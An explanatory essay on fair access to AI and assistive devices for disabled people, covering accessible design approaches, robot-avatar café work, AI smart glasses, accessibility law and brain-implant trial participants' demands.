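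For the access floor, Bonagiri and colleagues suggest public provision, insurance, accessibility requirements, quality standards, and protection for marginalised groups against inferior systems. The refusal floor also needs a quality standard, because a counter that opens for two hours a week gives people little real choice.

The refusal floor protects people better in public services than in competition. Suppose two equally able people apply for one job, and an enhancement raises one of them by 10 points on an IQ-like scale. With the same day-to-day variation as in the earlier example, the other applicant's chance of getting the job falls from 50% to about 32%. A rule against demanding the enhancement wouldn't change this, since the employer never demanded it. It isn't clear whether an applicant who loses the job this way has lost "access to work" in the sense that Bonagiri and colleagues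 intend.

People may also want to refuse being modelled. Bonagiri and colleagues warn of "shadow twins", models that an employer, insurer or political campaign builds from someone's data without their knowledge. An insurer could use one to predict the behaviour of a person who has never used a twin. The researchers want people to have the right to know when someone is modelling them and to challenge the model's conclusions.

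Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of access doesn't limit what those at the top can do. A tenant with one AI agent is better off than a tenant with none, but still at a disadvantage against a landlord with a thousand agents that negotiate and litigate. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore suggest limits on how many agents with wide authority an institution can run at once in fields such as employment, politics and public services. A company could get around such a limit by replacing a hundred slow agents with one fast one. Limits on what the agents may do, such as how many eviction claims a landlord can file in a month, would be harder to evade.

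## Accessible design and what it can achieve

Accessible design means building devices so that people with different bodies, incomes and skills can use them. Without it, guaranteed access to a device does little for someone who can't operate it. A blind person can't use a free assistant that answers only on a screen, and someone with a tremor may be unable to press the button that starts it. Accessible design mostly addresses the benefit gap, although it can also affect the price.

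### One pair of glasses, designed four ways

Suppose a company makes smart glasses. The wearer taps or swipes a touch strip on one arm of the frame, messages appear on a small display in front of one eye, and an AI assistant answers questions aloud.

If the company retrofits accessibility, it sells the glasses first and deals with complaints afterwards. An update might enlarge the text, and a clip-on button might help people who can't swipe. Retrofits can work well. In 2019 Yuhang Zhao and colleagues built 14 tools, including a magnifier, for people with low vision who use virtual reality. Nine of the tools worked in existing programs without any work by their developers, and 11 people with low vision finished tasks faster and more accurately with the tools. But a software update can't fix a hardware problem, such as a touch strip that is too narrow for a shaky finger.

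Universal design, an idea associated with the American architect Ronald Mace, aims to make a single product that as many people as possible can use without adapting it. The glasses would give every message as both text and speech, accept every command by voice, touch or phone, and leave room for a hearing aid behind the ear. They would also work with a cheap phone and a poor connection. But one design rarely suits everybody. Kerb ramps let wheelchair users cross a street, but blind pedestrians had used the kerb to tell where the road began, so cities had to add textured paving.

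Ability-based design, which Jacob Wobbrock and colleagues set out in 2011, makes the device adapt to the person. With smart glasses, for example, a new wearer would make a dozen taps, and the glasses would measure how far each tap missed and adjust the touch strip's sensitivity. Someone who couldn't tap might nod instead. Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues had tested the principle on computers in 2008. People with motor impairments took a short pointing and clicking test, and software used the results to generate personalized screen controls. Participants worked 26% faster and made 73% fewer errors than with the manufacturers' standard controls. However, the device then holds a record of its owner's impairments, which an insurer or employer might want.

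Co-design concerns who makes the decisions, so a company can combine it with any of these approaches. It would pay disabled people to help its engineers decide whether to use a touch strip at all. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research, cites co-design work with people who have aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. The participants found the gestures burdensome, the display cluttered and the glasses too conspicuous, and better AI would not have solved any of these problems.

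### A café staffed by robots and their pilots

The Avatar Robot Cafe in Tokyo employs disabled people, known as pilots, who serve customers from home by operating robots over the internet. It had 65 pilots when *I am both here and there* (Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) described a new way of working there. Until then, each pilot had controlled one robot per shift, so one greeted customers at the door, another assigned them a table, a third took the order and a fourth brought the drinks.

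The change began when the café let pilots play with the robots after closing time, and one tried operating two at once. Six pilots then spent four months helping researchers build a system for running up to four robots at once. Two used eye movements and adapted clickers, three used a mouse and keyboard, and one used a tablet. Fitting four sets of controls on one screen made the buttons for turning a robot's head too small, so the team let pilots click on the camera view and steer with the cursor. The team left the largest robot's controls unchanged because pilots didn't want to relearn them.

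The researchers tested the system in a one-hour shift with 24 customers at six tables. Each pilot accompanied a group from the door to its table, sometimes talking through one robot while waving with another. The pilots said they had more control over their work, and customers described smoother, more personal service. The work was also mentally demanding. One pilot was driving a robot back to the kitchen when a passing customer waved, and she couldn't reply because she was talking to her own table through another robot.

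All six pilots had struggled to find satisfactory work before the café, and four disliked the isolation of other remote jobs. The design gave them access to a kind of work that had been closed to them. The trial is weak evidence about anyone else, because two-thirds of the customers had visited before, many had probably come because they liked the café, and there was no ordinary shift for comparison. Barbareschi and colleagues also suggest that everyday experience with assistive technology makes disabled people especially good at managing several robots. That is plausible, but the trial had no non-disabled pilots for comparison.

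Longer trials followed. *Parallel avatar long-term experiment using multiple robotic avatars* (Kawaguchi, Barbareschi and colleagues, 2023) describes one that lasted a month. The Japanese research funder JST describes a six-week experiment in May and June 2023, in which some pilots controlled several robots and others worked in pairs to control one.

Loi's worry about one worker replacing several applies here too. The one-hour trial used six pilots for six tables, and a full ordinary shift uses seven, so almost all the benefit was a more interesting job. A different owner could use the same software to make each pilot serve three tables. Working from home by robot may also reduce the pressure on employers to make their buildings accessible, the kind of trade-off that disability scholars fear.

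### Fitting a device to one body

Mass-produced devices fit average bodies best. *WRLKit* (Saberpour Abadian, Otaran et al., 2023) presents software that lets people without training in robotics design a wearable robotic limb for a particular person. The user performs the intended task in front of an ordinary camera, and the software records body size and posture. The user then marks on a 3D figure where the limb should attach and what it should reach. The software looks for a light, compact design that doesn't slip on the skin or bump into the wearer, and exports files for a 3D printer and a laser cutter.

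The design depends on the wearer's size. For a robotic arm that simulates touch in virtual reality by stroking the wearer's forearm with a brush, the software produced links with a total length of 55 cm for someone 195 cm tall and 47 cm for someone 165 cm tall.

Six people tried the software, three with experience in robotics and three designers without it. Once they had learned the tool, all of them completed at least one design unaided, in seven minutes on average. The paper doesn't describe any of them as disabled, and the researchers chose the tasks in advance. The results are simple prototypes. The software doesn't account for the weight of whatever the limb will pick up, and it doesn't program how the limb moves. It lowers the cost of design, but not the cost of motors, control software or safety testing.

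*ExoKit* (Muehlhaus, Liggesmeyer and Steimle) offers something similar for arm exoskeletons, using 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts. The need for accessible designs is clearest in medicine. *Digital Design Workflow for Individualized 2-DOF Ankle Exoskeletons* (Schmidt, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limited use of robotic exoskeletons in rehabilitation to high cost and poor personal fit. Its method estimates the orientation of a patient's ankle joints so that the device can turn about the same axes as the foot.

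Li and colleagues describe work by Praneeth Perera and others on 3D-printed interfaces that produce a feeling of touch by passing small electric currents through the skin. The interfaces also sense how hard the finger is pressing, which matters because pressing harder changes the contact with the electrodes and so can change how strong the current feels. Li and colleagues also mention a project that translates music into physical sensations for people with hearing impairments.

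Adele Tong, Anusha Withana and others have also organised workshop discussions on how to co-design such devices, including one at a 2024 conference in Melbourne. For their 2025 workshop, Li and colleagues planned to ask for cases in which users' input had drastically changed a design. Their call for participants named academics, people from industry and policy experts, but not disabled users. Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed influential research in the wider field of how people interact with computers. They remark in *Let's Talk Futures* that unequal access to future technologies also remains under-examined.

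### AI glasses for blind, deaf and motor-impaired people

Blind people have been among the most enthusiastic users of AI glasses, because glasses with a camera at eye level can describe a room or read a label while both hands are busy. Researchers haven't always studied what blind people want. In *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?*, Gamage, Do and colleagues (2025) collected 646 studies of assistive AI from two and a half years, asked 24 blind or low-vision people to rank the uses those studies covered, and found a weak match between the rankings and the research. Participants preferred devices worn on the head and wanted to talk to them.

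Tests with users are small but fairly encouraging. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes a system called LifeInsight that answers questions about what the wearer is looking at. Thirteen blind or low-vision people each tried it in six everyday situations, and 63 of 78 attempts succeeded. With another system, four blind people completed three paper forms after practising. A failure rate of about one in five is tolerable for finding a coffee cup but dangerous for reading the dose on a medicine bottle, especially as the wearer may be unable to notice the mistake. Some systems also need a good mobile connection, which excludes people in places without one.

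*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), another survey, lists specialised products for low vision such as OrCam MyEye, Envision Glasses and eSight Go. These have typically cost thousands of dollars, whereas Meta's first Ray-Ban glasses with an AI assistant started at about $300. Since 2024, blind wearers of the Meta glasses have been able to use the free service Be My Eyes to call a sighted volunteer, who describes what the camera shows. The makers of mass-market glasses decide which functions to offer, but *WhatsAI* (2025) describes a prototype that lets blind enthusiasts build their own AI functions for the Meta glasses.

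For deaf people, the main benefit is captions that appear in the wearer's view during a conversation. *From Seeing to Acting* notes that lightweight glasses without a camera can display these captions, and that a camera can help show who is speaking. Captions are less useful to people whose first language is a sign language and who read the written language less easily. A company that tested its captions only on people who lost their hearing late in life would miss this.

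Some people with motor impairments cannot use hand gestures, and unclear speech can rule out voice control too. One alternative is a wristband that reads the electrical activity of the muscles. Meta's researchers reported in *Nature* in July 2025 that their version worked for new users without individual calibration. People wrote about 21 words a minute with it by making handwriting movements, and adjusting the software to an individual user improved its performance by 16%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tested the wristband with people who have spinal cord injuries, because muscles too weak to move a hand can still produce a signal. The wristband is sold with Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses.

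Glasses can also remind people about appointments, medicines or where they left their keys, which would help someone with memory problems. But McGill and colleagues point out that frequently misplacing keys can be a sign of declining memory, and a person whose glasses always find them may not notice that anything is wrong.

### Standards and law for headsets

*XR Accessibility User Requirements*, published in 2021 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, lists what disabled people need from extended reality. Users should be able to perform an action without making the physical movement, so that someone who can't swing an arm can still play virtual tennis. Deafblind users should be able to send text to a second device, such as a braille display. People with hearing in one ear need a mono sound option because they may miss sound that seems to come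 from a particular direction. Someone who feels overwhelmed needs a quick way to reach a calm place. The document is guidance for designers and has no pass mark, so nobody can certify a headset against it.

The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 EU directive, has since 28 June 2025 made accessibility a legal requirement for new computers, smartphones, e-readers, cash machines and some other products, and for services such as online shops and consumer banking. Manufacturers must present information through more than one sense and provide alternatives to controls that require fine motor skills. Companies can avoid a requirement by showing that it would impose a disproportionate burden or fundamentally change the product.

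The directive doesn't name headsets, so whether it covers them depends on its definitions. It includes general-purpose computers that can do the most common consumer computing tasks, and excludes specialised computers built into other electronics. Apple's Vision Pro, which runs a browser, email and office software, probably counts as a general-purpose computer. A headset sold mainly for games may not, and glasses that depend on a phone are even harder to classify. The directive's list of services doesn't include AI assistants, but web pages that sell subscriptions to them must be accessible.

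Research on headsets suggests that such rules are needed. In 2020 Martez Mott and colleagues interviewed 16 people with limited mobility and identified seven barriers in virtual reality, including putting on the headset, using two controllers at once and keeping the controllers in view. Some of these barriers arise before any software starts, so even a perfectly accessible app wouldn't remove them.

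Headsets differ widely in accessibility. When the Vision Pro went on sale in 2024, it had a built-in screen reader, which speaks the contents of the display. Users could also control it by moving their eyes, head or wrist, or with a switch. Meta's Quest headsets had no built-in screen reader at the time. The Vision Pro cost nearly 12 times as much as the Quest 3S, which Meta launched the same year, so blind buyers with little money had the worst options.

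### What people with brain implants ask for

People with experimental brain implants have more at stake in a design than most users, and some of them formed the BCI Pioneers Coalition, which published its first recommendations on 10 November 2026. According to the coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), the recommendations came from a year of online discussions among trial participants, and two Canadian academics helped to organise and draft the text. The text covers 13 areas and is meant as a first step towards a binding code of practice.

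Several recommendations concern who gets into a trial. Some doctors and therapists are reluctant to tell patients about trials. The Pioneers want them to pass on the information and let the patient decide. The Pioneers also suggest advertising in rehabilitation centres and ask for reasonable flexibility in the eligibility rules. Without such changes, places may go mostly to people who already know a researcher or have time to search the registries.

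They also want recognition for the work. Ian Burkhart, who founded the coalition, was paralysed from the chest down in a diving accident in 2010 and later tried an implant to control his hand. He went to the laboratory for four hours two or three days a week, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Burkhart suggests that participants might like to be named as collaborators or co-authors. The group also wants participants to be able to access their own brain data at any time and share it with their doctors. Galen Buckwalter, another of its leaders, told The Record that researchers "have a piece of me there".

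Burkhart's implant was removed in 2021 because of an infection, and he lost the movement he had regained. The Pioneers ask researchers to maintain devices for a reasonable period after a trial, give participants plenty of time to prepare for removal and set aside money to support them through surgery. *What happens after a neural implant study* reports that the United States has no uniform requirement to provide any services after a trial. Some participants have the implant taken out, and others live with one that no longer works.

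Researchers disagree about how much they owe participants after a trial ends. *Brain Pioneers and Moral Entanglement* (2025) argues that because participants entrust researchers with access to their brains, researchers and funders have special obligations to them, including one about continued access to a device that helps. *Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research* notes that continued use requires specialist care, technical expertise, advanced hospitals and a lot of money, and may have to stop if the device proves unsafe, ineffective or unprofitable.

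If support cost $20,000 a year for each of 30 participants, five years of it would cost $3 million. A large company could absorb that, but a university laboratory probably couldn't. A strict duty to provide support might therefore leave implant research to big companies, unless public funders included the cost in their grants. The Pioneers' phrase "a reasonable period" could mean one year or ten, and Newsroom America notes criticism that some of the guidelines are vague and reflect a small group. Tu's compatible proposal from the medical side is a safety record that follows each participant from before surgery to the end of use, and that participants and caregivers help shape.

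Without support after trials, the people who took the greatest risks could lose the benefit just as insured patients began to receive an improved version.

### Does designing for disabled people help everyone?

Advocates of accessible design often say that it helps everybody, and cite kerb ramps, which people with prams and suitcases also use. Captions are a better-measured example. The British regulator Ofcom estimated in 2006 that 7.5 million people in the UK used television subtitles, and that 6 million of them had no hearing impairment. Audiobooks also owe much to the recordings that American organisations made for blind readers in the 1930s.

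Mass-market products can also benefit disabled people. A widely used Windows screen reader once cost around $1,000. In 2009 Apple included one in the iPhone at no extra charge, so blind owners could use the same phone as everyone else.

Accessibility features cost each buyer less when they are built into a popular product, because more people share the cost of development. Suppose software that lets glasses read text aloud to blind wearers costs $10 million to develop. A specialist company that sells 10,000 pairs has to recover $1,000 from each buyer, while a company that sells 5 million pairs to the general public needs only $2 from each.

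Accessible design works best for software, and much less well for hardware that few people want or that has to fit one body. The iBOT, a powered wheelchair that could climb stairs and raise its user to standing height, went on sale in the United States in 2003 for more than $20,000. Medicare covered only a fraction of the price, and the manufacturer stopped selling the chair in 2009. It returned about ten years later, still at a high price. The design met its users' needs, but hardly anyone could afford it. Medical exoskeletons have a similar problem. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) have a different limit: a BCI can't help people whose brain signals it can't read unless it offers them another means of control.

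Even simple devices don't spread by themselves. The World Health Organization and UNICEF reported in 2022 that more than 2.5 billion people needed at least one assistive product, such as a wheelchair, a hearing aid or a communication app. In the countries they surveyed, the share of people who had the products they needed ranged from 3% to 90%. Engineers worked out how to make good wheelchairs long ago, but the poorest countries lack the money, trained staff and suppliers to provide them.

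Usage limits on AI assistants can also disadvantage disabled people, who may need to use them far more than others do. For example, a free limit of 50 requests a day would be plenty for a sighted person who asks three questions a day. A blind person whose glasses described the surroundings once a minute would reach that limit in 50 minutes, and would need 600 requests to cover ten hours.
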